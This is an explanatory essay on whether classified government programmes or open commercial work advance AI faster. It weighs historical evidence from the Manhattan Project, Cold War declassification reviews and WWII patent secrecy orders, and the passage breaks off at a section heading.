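# Do classified government programmes or open commercial development advance AI faster?

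## What is compared and how speed is judged

Governments and companies both fund research in artificial intelligence (AI), and both keep some of their findings secret. A common view in AI policy is that secrecy slows research, so commercial developers, who work more openly, will advance AI faster than any classified government programme. People who hold this view usually cite the pace of modern technology companies, while those who doubt it usually cite the atomic bomb, which the United States built in secret in about three years.

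If secrecy slows AI development a lot, a government that moved its country's best AI work into a classified programme would lose the lead to developers who stayed outside it, and there would be little reason to worry that some agency already has a hidden system far ahead of the public ones. If secrecy slows development only slightly, neither conclusion follows. The size of the effect may also depend on what the developer hides. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate matters, and a developer can be open about one of them and secretive about the rest.

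### Who pays, and who may look

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people it has cleared, for reasons of national security. Under compartmentalisation, or need-to-know, even cleared people get only the information their task requires, so the rules may forbid two people with the same clearance, in the same building, to discuss their work with each other.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential. The law protects it against theft and broken contracts, but a rival may still discover it independently, or buy the product and take it apart. Open publication means releasing methods and results so that anyone can check and build on them.

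Classification can restrict people whom trade secrecy cannot. Arvin Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, cites the case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned to print an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb. In 1979 a federal court blocked publication on the grounds that it would harm the national interest. A company could not get such an order against an outsider who had worked out its trade secret by honest means.

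The question combines two separate comparisons, government against commercial (who pays for and directs the research) and classified against open (who may see it). Together they give four combinations, and there are real examples of each.

| | Closed to outsiders | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **A government pays and directs** | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | The Human Genome Project, which released its DNA sequence to the public |
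| **A company pays and directs** | GPT-4, whose architecture and training data OpenAI kept back at its release in 2023 | The transistor, which Bell Telephone Laboratories invented in 1947 and which researchers developed largely in the open |

The popular claim compares closed government work with open company work. If the company advances AI faster, this comparison can't show whether the cause is openness or companies' greater speed at hiring, buying equipment and dropping bad ideas. Comparing a closed government project with an open one can separate these explanations, as can comparing a closed company with a closed agency. "Open commercial development" is also only partly accurate for AI, because the leading companies now keep much of their method as trade secrets.

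A project belongs in the government row if the government funds and directs it, wherever the work is done. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded university laboratories to work on radar and on the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. The researchers were often professors on their own campuses, but Quist notes that the secrecy was sometimes very strict. This comparison counts their work as closed government work.

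### Four meanings of "faster"

Speed can be judged in four ways. The first is the time a programme takes to reach a goal fixed in advance, such as exploding a bomb or returning photographs from a satellite. The second is how much the frontier, meaning the best performance anywhere, improves each year. The third is how long a result takes to spread to users in other firms, agencies or countries. The fourth is follow-on invention, the later work that builds on a discovery, which researchers often measure by citations.

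A programme can do very well by one of these and badly by another, as happened with the nuclear reactor. Two German chemists reported the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and by December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team, working in secret in Chicago, had a chain reaction running. Four years from a chemistry result to a working reactor is extremely quick. But other people could do little with it, and follow-on invention lagged for more than a decade. According to the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, research on peaceful uses of reactors picked up remarkably, in the United States and abroad, only once the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s.

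Even this example is imperfect evidence. The board gave no figures, and in 1954 the US Congress changed the law to let private companies own reactors, so the rules on who could see the work and who could direct it loosened at nearly the same time.

The right measure of speed depends on who is asking. A government that fears a war wants to reach its goal as early as possible and may not care about citations. Someone asking whether a country will have a strong AI industry in twenty years should care a great deal about how widely advances spread and whether they lead to further inventions.

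### How secrecy slows research

Quist wrote for the people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, and he takes for granted that some information must stay secret. This makes his chapter on the drawbacks of secrecy more interesting than the usual complaint about it.

He starts by observing that science mostly advances in small steps. Somebody finds a result, others repeat and check it, and it joins a stock of knowledge that the whole field uses. Nobody can predict who will take the next step or which results they will need. Classifying a result removes it from the stock. Researchers without clearance then spend months finding it again instead of working on a new problem, or they never find it and miss whatever it would have led to.

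The same loss happens between fields, where it is harder to notice because people don't know what they are missing. Physicists discovered X-rays, which doctors then used to treat cancer, and long-distance communication goes back indirectly to Galvani's experiments with frogs' legs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, conceded to a Senate committee in 1946 that a scientist does better work the more he knows of his own and related fields. He said the security rules were perhaps reducing that ability in some instances, but he thought security mattered more.

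Secrecy hinders people inside classified programmes as well as outsiders. In an ordinary laboratory, news from elsewhere tends to arrive through one well-connected colleague, who passes it on in conversation. People who study research organisations call this colleague a gatekeeper. Quist reports that classified fields show no sign of gatekeepers and rely mostly on written reports. The need-to-know rule is a likely reason, because a colleague who could solve a problem may hold the right clearance and still not be allowed to hear about it.

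Secrecy also weakens peer review. A classified report has few readers, and perhaps none of them knows the subject well enough to catch a mistake, so a team can stay on a dead-end path for longer. Quist's most concrete case is from 1912 and 1913, when the British navy chose a system for aiming its ships' guns and kept both the candidates and the selection process secret. Secrecy was a major factor in its choice of an inferior system, which did the navy serious harm at the Battle of Jutland.

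Secrecy can also discourage scientists. Many work partly for the respect of their peers, and they have less to work for if their peers cannot read their results. Some refuse classified jobs altogether. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, complained that it had trouble filling posts because scientists expected to do only classified work and lose the chance to publish. By 1970 the Defense Science Board was hearing that highly classified laboratories found it increasingly hard to recruit the most brilliant people, and one member of its task force predicted that in another decade American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. But the work itself evidently attracted some scientists, even when it was secret. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that its best weapons scientists would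 leave if they could no longer test nuclear weapons.

Secure rooms, guards, clearances and inventories also cost money. Quist repeats an estimate that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project, but warns that nobody has measured the indirect costs well.

The mechanisms on the list are plausible, and several are supported by a real case, but there is little measurement of their effects. Much of the support is testimony from eminent scientists, and none of it measures how many months secrecy adds to a project. One of the comparisons is with Soviet science, where isolated institutes duplicated each other's work and new ideas spread slowly. But the Soviet state also planned and paid for nearly everything, so this comparison also cannot separate the effects of the two differences in the table.

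The mechanisms also affect the four measures of speed unequally. Duplication and lost exchange between fields slow both spread and follow-on invention almost by definition. The mechanisms that could delay reaching a goal are weak review, poor internal communication and difficult hiring, and a programme with enough good people inside might avoid their worst effects.

### Cherished errors

Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, adds a mechanism that concerns power more than information. Kantrowitz, a professor of engineering at Dartmouth College who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, warns that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness.

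He separates ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from cherished errors, which somebody powerful wants to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, people fight over cherished errors in meetings and journals, and outsiders can join in. In a secret project, the critic can appeal only to the hierarchy, which may well include the person who cherishes the error. The dispute then becomes a political battle in technical language, and the side with more political strength wins.

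Kantrowitz limits the claim in two ways. First, secrecy does little harm when the planned advance is small, because most of the progress comes from planning and there are few serious errors to find. It does great harm when the advance is large, because the speed of progress then depends on trial and error. Second, the abuse of secrecy spreads gradually from person to person, so a new organisation that a country sets up in an emergency and staffs with people used to open science can work well in secret for a while. He was convinced that the Second World War would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

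This would explain how a wartime project could be both secret and quick, but if every fast secret project counts as young and every slow one as old, it is hard to see what would refute the theory. Kantrowitz gives few concrete cases and cites few sources. A proper test would compare secret organisations of different ages to see whether the older ones do worse. The National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, has worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline between the 1950s and the 1980s. This is weak evidence in both directions, because its funding changed over that time and outsiders see little of its successes or its waste. It still casts doubt on the idea that decay is inevitable. That matters to a government deciding whether to accept the drawbacks of secrecy, because a steady drawback is very different from one that keeps growing.

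Companies are a bigger problem for the theory because most develop their products in secret, yet they do not seem to stall as it predicts. Perhaps secrecy does slow them, and technology would advance faster if they were more open. Or competition may correct mistakes as open criticism does elsewhere, since a firm that keeps a bad design loses customers, and if it never learns, a better-run firm replaces it. Commercial secrecy is also milder than classification. Much of it ends when the product ships, and a firm can bring in an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement far more easily than an agency can get one cleared.

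If competition is the right explanation, secrecy hurts a government project only when the project also lacks a close rival. A secret project in a tight race might do perfectly well, so expectations of a classified AI programme would depend on whether it had a close rival.

### Ten years or twenty

The idea that the drawbacks of secrecy appear late is much older than Kantrowitz. After the atomic bombings of August 1945, Manhattan Project scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and the project's contractors pressed the army to release reports on their wartime work. In November Groves asked his scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, to draft a policy. Tolman put together a committee of people who had just seen secret research succeed on an enormous scale. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by the US Energy Department's OSTI, lists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence among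 the committee's members.

They sorted the project's topics into three groups: those to release at once, those whose release would serve the country's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep back. In a general statement that Quist reproduces, they thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within the next five or ten years. But they believed that doing so "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on, and that the greatest strength over two decades would come from completely free and open development of science.

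This was a forecast, and nobody tried the alternative. It implies that secret programmes should look good early and worse as the decades pass, which can be checked against history. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents, and OSTI notes that many scientists outside the project dismissed this as insignificant.

A quarter of a century later, after the committee's twenty years had passed, the Defense Science Board returned to the question. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired its task force, whose members included Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and that one year was a more reasonable assumption, because others would discover it independently, steal it or learn of it in some other way. Elaborate American and Soviet secrecy had not delayed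 the British or Chinese hydrogen bombs for long. The task force thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the amount of scientific and technical information it classified by perhaps as much as 90 percent.

They think the remaining secrecy should apply close to the factory, to detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques of the sort that companies guard as proprietary, and that basic research and most early development should be open. A government that took this advice would look rather like a technology company that publishes its science and hides its production methods, which makes the contrast between the two rows of the table much less stark.

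Besides reactors, the task force offered two cases. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research in those fields. The members also doubted that transistor technology would have developed so successfully without essentially open research. Both cases are suggestive, but the group was short of time and staff, wrote only that declassification "probably" helped, and did not compare these fields with similar ones that stayed secret. Peacetime demand could explain some of the growth in computing.

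### What secrecy can speed up

The most familiar argument on the other side is that trade secrets encourage research. A company that had to publish everything would be paying for its competitors' research. Keeping a method secret lets it earn back what it spent, so some research happens only because the result can be hidden. Commercial secrecy also leaves room for useful sharing that would be a crime for an engineer on a classified project. Quist describes Eric von Hippel's finding that engineers with a technical problem sometimes ask their counterparts at rival firms for help. The counterparts give it if the know-how is not crucial to their own advantage and they expect a favour in return.

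Secrecy may also protect risky ideas, because open scrutiny can suppress them. An official who must defend every choice in public will lean towards choices that are easy to defend, and a strange idea with a one-in-ten chance of working is not. Kantrowitz thinks that closed hierarchies suppress unexpected suggestions, and they surely do sometimes. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, which a formal model, discussed later with the CORONA spy satellite, helps to make more precise.

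In a race, a programme's lead depends on its rival's speed as much as on its own. If secrecy delays a programme by six months and its rival by a year, the programme is slower but six months further ahead. Something like this happened with graphite. German physicists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on using graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. The Americans measured it correctly, withheld the figure from publication and built their first reactors with graphite. Quist thinks German research would probably have gone very differently if the physicists had known the correct figure.

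Results like that are probably rare. In March and April 1939, groups in three countries worked out, within a few weeks of one another, roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus gives off, so secrecy would have given any one of them very little advantage. An official American report, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), estimated that the information disclosed in international negotiations on atomic energy would be worth at most a year to a country capable of building a bomb within five years. Still, a year may matter a lot in an arms race, and openness may not be mutual. Seitz himself, with the physicist Eugene Wigner, said after a conference in Geneva in 1955, fifteen years before his task force reported, that it would be very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and gave nothing back.

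A government can also concentrate a large share of a country's talent and money on one goal. The Manhattan Project did so under tight compartmentalisation, with results that Quist calls excellent. He explains that most of the world's experts in the field were inside the project, so information still flowed among the people best able to use it. The Defense Science Board reasoned in the same way, but added that this condition no longer held by 1970, because so many competent technologists had at most a loose connection to military research. Concentration comes from government money and direction, so an open project could have it too. But it affects how much secrecy slows a project, because secrecy does less harm when nearly everyone who could help already has a clearance than when most of them work elsewhere.

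## The Manhattan Project

The United States Army took over the work on an atomic bomb in the summer of 1942 and tested one on 16 July 1945. Few large projects have reached a fixed goal faster, and people who call for a national AI project often cite this one as their model. The project was also extremely secret. Its speed alone does not show whether the secrecy helped, made no difference or wasted time, and people inside the project were already arguing about that at the time.

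### Physics that anyone could read

The discoveries that made the bomb possible were public. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, a short history for the US Department of Energy, traces them through twenty years of ordinary physics. The last major discovery came just before Christmas 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atomic nucleus, and found that the uranium nuclei had split into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that each split must release an enormous amount of energy. They told Niels Bohr, who was about to sail for New York, and before the end of January 1939 he and Enrico Fermi had shared the news at a physics conference in Washington.

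A uranium nucleus also releases neutrons when it splits. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the resulting chain reaction can supply power or, if uncontrolled, explode. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, thought of the chain reaction in London later that year and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In March 1939 he and Fermi were separately measuring the neutrons at Columbia University in New York. Szilard wanted physicists to keep such results to themselves. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed.

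Keeping the discovery secret would probably not have gained much time. Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and Quist notes that groups in Paris and Berkeley were very close to discovering this splitting, called fission, when the Germans did. He thinks other countries would have discovered it within a few months even if Germany had hidden the result. Germany might not have managed to hide it anyway, because the journal editor who collected the manuscript was a British agent.

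Governments took notice almost as simultaneously as the physicists had. According to Quist's approximate dates, six countries began organised work on military uses of uranium within about eighteen months of each other.

| Country | Start of organised work | Position at the end of the war in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Spring 1939, around Joliot-Curie | The German occupation had ended the work in Paris in 1940 |
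| Germany | Summer 1939, with army money | Little nearer to a weapon than at the start of the war |
| United States | October 1939 | One bomb tested and two dropped on Japan |
| Britain | March 1940 | Its scientists had joined the American project |
| Soviet Union | July 1940, at first without a specifically military aim | A growing programme, four years from its first test |
| Japan | Late 1940 | Several particle accelerators and no bomb |

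All six were largely government efforts, and all became at least partly secret, so secrecy alone can hardly explain why only one succeeded. Gosling attributes the difference to circumstances. Britain was fighting for survival and could not spare the resources, the German government never managed a coherent strategy, and Japan ran short of materials. The United States entered the war late and had an ocean on either side. The six countries differed in too many ways for a clean test of secrecy's effect, but the comparison makes it hard to credit secrecy with the American speed.

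### Two years on a small budget

The American committee first met on 21 October 1939, after Albert Einstein had written to President Roosevelt with Szilard's help. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, remembers asking for $2,000 to buy graphite, and perhaps $6,000 in all. The army's representative replied at length that troop morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner politely answered that, if so, perhaps somebody should cut the army's budget. The physicists got their money, but not until the following spring.

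The committee named an atomic bomb as a possibility in its first report to Roosevelt, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945. The committee also recommended obtaining 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements.

Szilard had also sought help from industry. Five days before the Washington meeting, he asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, which he promised to return undamaged. The director of research, W. F. Barrett, said that he was a gambling man but wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The company later wrote that it would sell the graphite but not lend it. Three years later, it accepted a government contract to help develop a uranium plant. In 1939 nobody could say what commercial use a chain reaction would have,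 so a company had little reason to pay to find out. The government was also hesitant, though slightly less so.

Szilard says that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, no one in the United States was running experiments to explore a chain reaction in natural uranium. Fermi had no graphite to work on, so he turned to cosmic rays. The work was delayed because the physicists lacked money and few people with money believed them. There was hardly any secrecy at the time that could have slowed them down.

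Secrecy came in gradually, and Szilard did more than anyone to introduce it. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it yet. That spring Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, a figure the Germans got wrong, and Szilard suggested keeping the result secret. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but the head of Columbia's physics department sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed unpublished. Szilard later became the project's sharpest critic of secrecy, but he objected to limits on what colleagues inside the project could tell each other. He still thought the work should be hidden from the enemy.

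### Thirty-four months

Money stopped being the main problem at the end of 1941, after a British study persuaded American officials that a bomb was feasible and the United States entered the war. The army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and put Groves, who had been overseeing the construction of the Pentagon, in charge in September. Within days he obtained the highest priority rating for materials. Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago that December. Construction at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, began in 1943, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened that spring. A pilot reactor started at Oak Ridge in November 1943 and a full-size one at Hanford in September 1944. The test in the New Mexico desert came thirty-four months after Groves took over.

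The project began with $6,000 and eventually cost about $2 billion. At its peak in 1944, it employed around 130,000 people, most of whom built and ran factories.

The factories existed to make the explosive material. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form suitable for a bomb. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions and weighs only about one percent more, so the two could be separated only by their difference in weight. According to Gosling, one laboratory machine of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to produce a gram. The alternative was plutonium, an element that forms from uranium inside a reactor, but in 1942 nobody had seen more than a speck of it.

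Groves pursued several methods at once, before he knew which was best. At Oak Ridge his contractors built a plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, another that forced uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, and later a third that used heat. None worked well enough alone, so the operators eventually passed partly enriched uranium from one plant to another. At Hanford the chemical company du Pont built reactors to make plutonium. Los Alamos worked on two ways of setting off the bomb. This proved essential, because in the summer of 1944 its physicists found that the simpler one, firing one lump of nuclear material into another as in a gun, would not work with plutonium from the reactors. They switched to implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives from all sides, and had it working within a year.

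An ordinary budget would have forced a choice between these methods, and an early wrong choice could have delayed the project by years. Trying several at once was hugely wasteful, but it was probably the most important thing Groves did to speed up the work. It did not depend directly on secrecy, though secrecy may have helped with the politics, since only a handful of people in Congress knew what they were paying for and nobody had to defend the waste in public.

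### Need to know, and one exception

Compartmentalisation in uranium work had begun two years before Groves arrived, and he made it systematic. Many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The need-to-know rule also applied to senior scientists, who needed permission to discuss their work with another site.

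In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves calls compartmentalisation the heart of security, because it limits how much any one person can reveal. He also claims that it greatly improved efficiency by making people stick to their own jobs. The project existed to produce a weapon, and he did not want curiosity about other people's work to distract scientists from their own.

Some evidence supports Groves. His deputy Kenneth Nichols, in *The Road to Trinity* (1987), describes a production race at the magnetic plant between physicists with doctorates and the young Tennessee women who normally ran the controls. The women, who had been told only to keep the dials within certain limits, won because the physicists kept stopping to investigate why a needle had moved. Nichols was not a neutral observer, but the story is believable. If engineers have already worked out how to do a job, an operator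 may do it faster without knowing the reasons for each step.

Groves reluctantly made an exception for the design of the bomb after Oppenheimer, whom he had chosen to direct Los Alamos, insisted that the scientists had to be able to talk to one another. The security risk was easier to accept because the laboratory stood on a remote mesa behind a fence, and censors read the mail. In April 1943 new arrivals learned at the start of a course of lectures that they were there to build a bomb. The scientific staff soon met regularly to discuss problems from across the laboratory.

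This freedom did not extend outside Los Alamos. Groves reprimanded Oppenheimer for discussing the plutonium schedule with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. The associate director, Edward Condon, resigned after a few weeks, largely because of the security rules.

Implosion is the best argument for the exception to compartmentalisation. It needed people who understood explosives, shock waves, metals and nuclear physics. Several important suggestions came from visitors, including the mathematician John von Neumann and members of the British mission. It is hard to imagine this working if each of them had known only one piece of the problem. But nobody tried to develop implosion in a strictly compartmentalised laboratory, so we can't know how much longer it would have taken.

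### Szilard's eighteen months

In February 1944 Szilard drafted a long list of complaints to put to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed the uranium work before the army took over. Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, traces the trouble to the autumn of 1940, when the authorities stopped groups working on related problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia, he and Fermi were studying fission while the chemist Harold Urey worked on separating uranium. Szilard had been discussing one separation method, the centrifuge, with Urey and had ideas for improving it. A new contract then barred him and Fermi from learning anything about the method.

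Szilard blames this ban for the project's worst oversight. He and Fermi had made the measurements needed to work out that a fairly small amount of pure uranium-235 would make a bomb. Urey was the person who most needed to know. Nobody made the connection, and the American government heard the answer from Britain in mid-1941. Szilard admits that his own mood was part of the cause, because the ban had discouraged him so much that he never wrote up some of the measurements.

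Szilard's complaints about the later years are mostly about who made decisions. In 1942 the army chose an engineering firm that nearly everyone at the Chicago laboratory thought was incapable of the task, and officials took four months to agree. A committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee so that it would be near the production plant. The move lost five months by Szilard's count, and the production reactors were then built in Washington State instead. He thinks a board of scientists from all parts of the project would have prevented such mistakes, but could not have worked while its members were forbidden to know about one another's projects. He therefore traces the bad decisions to compartmentalisation, but managers can ignore good advice without secrecy too.

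He also describes a decline in morale among the Chicago scientists that would not appear in any schedule. He writes that one could once have plotted their morale by counting the office lights on after dinner, and that by 1944 the lights were out.

Szilard told a Senate committee on 10 December 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, as Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* for the *New York Times*. His best guess was that the bomb could have been ready in about the spring of 1944. The committee's chairman advised an army captain to get the transcript to Groves in case he wanted to reply.

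Szilard presented his date as a guess, but a rough calculation gives a similar one. By his account, the project had enough money from January 1942, about forty-two months before the test. He told the senators that the Americans should have understood in the autumn of 1940 that a small bomb was possible. Counting the same forty-two months from October 1940 gives April 1944.

The calculation works only if the government would have committed as fully in 1940, when the country was at peace, as it did after Pearl Harbor. This seems unlikely. In June 1940 a committee of scientists under Urey recommended spending about half a million dollars, but officials dissolved the committee at its first meeting, partly because some members were recent immigrants and Congress might object.

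Szilard also did not address a problem with the dates. By March 1940, about six months before the ban at Columbia, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, had calculated that a small bomb was possible. American physicists could still talk freely then, but they missed this possibility. Fermi was interested in making a reactor work and paid little attention to bombs as late as 1941. Compartmentalisation probably made the oversight harder to correct, but did not cause it.

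Szilard's technical judgement was not always right either. He gave the Hanford reactors and the gas plant at Oak Ridge little better than an even chance of success, and both worked. He accused du Pont of wasting time on an illusion of safety. But its engineers had insisted on adding spare channels for uranium fuel, and when the first big Hanford reactor mysteriously shut down in September 1944, loading those channels got it running again.

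Szilard also had personal reasons to be angry. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, and would have sent it if Compton had not intervened. According to the Department of Energy, Groves then kept Szilard under surveillance and refused to stop in June 1943, despite what Groves himself called "the barrenness of the results". These grievances don't make Szilard wrong. His examples are useful, and some of the problems he described probably did delay the work by months. The eighteen months looks like an upper limit, and a lack of money and interest seems to account for much of the lost time.

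### Two stories from Feynman

Richard Feynman was a young physicist at Los Alamos. In his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, he told two stories about what happened when people did not know the purpose of their work.

The army sent bright high-school graduates with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run calculations for the bomb on IBM punched-card machines, but did not tell them what the numbers meant. The group completed three problems in nine months. When Feynman took over, he said that somebody had to tell them, and Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers. Feynman then gave them a lecture explaining the work. They became excited, worked at night without supervision and began inventing better procedures. They completed nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

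The group's improvement had several possible causes besides the lecture, although people tell the story as though the lecture explained all of it. The group also had a new manager, nine months of practice, and a way of running two or three problems through the machines at once by using cards of different colours. Some of these improvements came from the young men themselves after they understood the task, so the lecture deserves part of the credit, but nobody could say how much. Feynman was also recalling events from thirty years earlier, in an account that reflected well on him.

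The other story took place at Oak Ridge, where the physicist Emilio Segrè had come from Los Alamos to check some measurements. He saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it like that once it was enriched in uranium-235. They saw no reason not to. The army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had assumed that smaller amounts were safe. The people at the plant did not know that a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction in solution, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. The radiation from such a reaction could kill anyone standing near, though the reaction would not destroy a city.

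Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain. Oppenheimer had told him that if the army objected, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how the material behaved. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Engineers then redesigned the storage and handling.

An accident at Oak Ridge could easily have held up the uranium for months. The Oak Ridge case is clearer evidence against compartmentalisation than the computing group, because the danger came directly from ignorance and ended once people were informed. It also shows a difficulty with Groves's rule that each person should know what the job requires. Somebody has to decide what that is, and the officials who decided had not realised that safe storage required some nuclear physics.

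### Where the speed came from

The most useful comparison is between the project before and after January 1942. Many of the same scientists worked on it throughout. Secrecy increased in 1940 and again when the army arrived, yet the work sped up enormously once it had money and the highest priority for labour and materials. Secrecy may still have slowed the work, but its effect was much smaller than that of the money.

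The project also benefited from talented people and a well-defined problem. The war gave most of the field's experts, including refugees from across Europe, a strong reason to join, and they knew what they were trying to make. Smyth says that by June 1940 the main questions were whether a chain reaction was possible, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether pure enough materials were available. These questions were difficult, but they were already clear from published physics. A secret programme that had to work out its own questions would have been in a much worse position.

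Kantrowitz's ideas about young secret organisations and about trial and error fit the project reasonably well. Its scientists had spent their careers publishing, and most expected to do so again. Groves was strictest about secrecy in the production plants, where people mostly followed procedures, and most lenient at Los Alamos, where they had to invent. Complaints were loudest where he was strict with inventors, as at the Chicago laboratory that succeeded Columbia's.

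An official 1946 report on America's wartime science, which Quist quotes, judged secrecy more harshly. It held that security lay in speed and achievement, and that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage". Quist took the quotation from a 1966 speech, whose speaker attributed it to the Office of Scientific Research and Development but did not name the report. The passage concerns wartime research in general. Its main evidence is that enemy scientists often independently discovered the techniques that Americans were guarding, which was true of radar but hardly of the atomic bomb. It gives no figure for the delay, so it adds the authority of people who had run the research but little evidence.

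### The Soviet bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb that was almost a copy of the American one. Most of the design had come from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission who had worked on uranium separation in New York and then on implosion at Los Alamos. Other spies at Los Alamos confirmed parts of it. Fuchs had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941, so he was already doing it when Szilard wrote, in his February 1944 draft for Bush, that no scientist in history had ever betrayed his government's trust in wartime.

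The open discussion at Los Alamos gave Fuchs more to pass on than he would have had in a single compartment. But compartmentalisation protects best against people who are not important to the work, and Fuchs was a leading theorist working directly on implosion. Even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him see much of the design.

The Americans' silence also helped to reveal their project. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the best-known American and British nuclear scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A Soviet atomic project began the following year, although Stalin gave it overwhelming priority only after Hiroshima. Soviet scientists then took four years to test a bomb, somewhat longer than the Americans had taken from the beginning of 1942, even though they had a stolen design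 and knew that it worked. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), cites estimates that without intelligence about the American bomb the Soviets would have had one by 1951 or 1952. By those estimates, espionage saved them two or three years. The estimates are plausible, since the Soviets tested an improved design of their own in 1951. In December 1945 a conference of scientists and educators in Denver, including Compton, forecast that other countries could have the bomb in three to five years, however much the United States kept secret. The Soviets, with some help from Fuchs, tested their first bomb a little under four years later.

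## Patent secrecy orders in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945, the United States Patent Office placed more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders. Because the orders covered so many inventions and lasted for different lengths of time, their effects are easier to measure than those of secrecy in the Manhattan Project, a single case that can't be rerun without it. Some of the applications came from companies that funded their own research and had no government research contract. For these companies, the government changed who could see the research without taking over its funding or direction.

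### How an order worked

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for explaining the invention to the public. A secrecy order suspended both the monopoly and the disclosure. Congress first allowed such orders in October 1917 and revived them on 1 July 1940, nearly a year and a half before the United States entered the war. The Commissioner of Patents could withhold a patent and forbid disclosure if publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense".

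In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross reconstructs the procedure from government archives. Each patent application went first to one of 65 examining divisions, organised by subject. The division's chief examiner sent anything related to national defence to a special office, where four agencies had reviewers: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which funded the wartime work on radar. If any reviewer asked for secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. Lifting an order early required all four agencies to agree and took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to play it safe and leave the order in effect.

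The order was a standard letter forbidding the applicant to reveal the invention to anyone outside the government without permission. It had no time limit, and applicants could not appeal it. At first the penalty was losing the patent, but from August 1941 an offender also risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could offer their inventions to the government and later sue for payment if it used them. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, mentions only a handful of such claims, few of which succeeded.

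The rules could also conflict with foreign patent requirements. National Cash Register stood to lose its patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which the American order prohibited.

Secrecy orders covered roughly one in 25 applications, but they were much more common in fields that mattered to the war. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that became patents, 45 percent of those in cryptography had been under an order, as had 38 percent in radar and 29 percent in synthetic resins and rubber. In the peak year for each field, the share was above 60 percent.

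On 30 August 1945, three days before Japan formally surrendered, a new commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies to discuss ending the programme. Some of the officials who had run it worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work and slow technical progress. Ooms gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions they still wanted to protect, and on 30 November the orders on all other inventions ended. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on atomic energy. Gross leaves atomic patents out of his study because those orders stayed in force.

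### A shared end date

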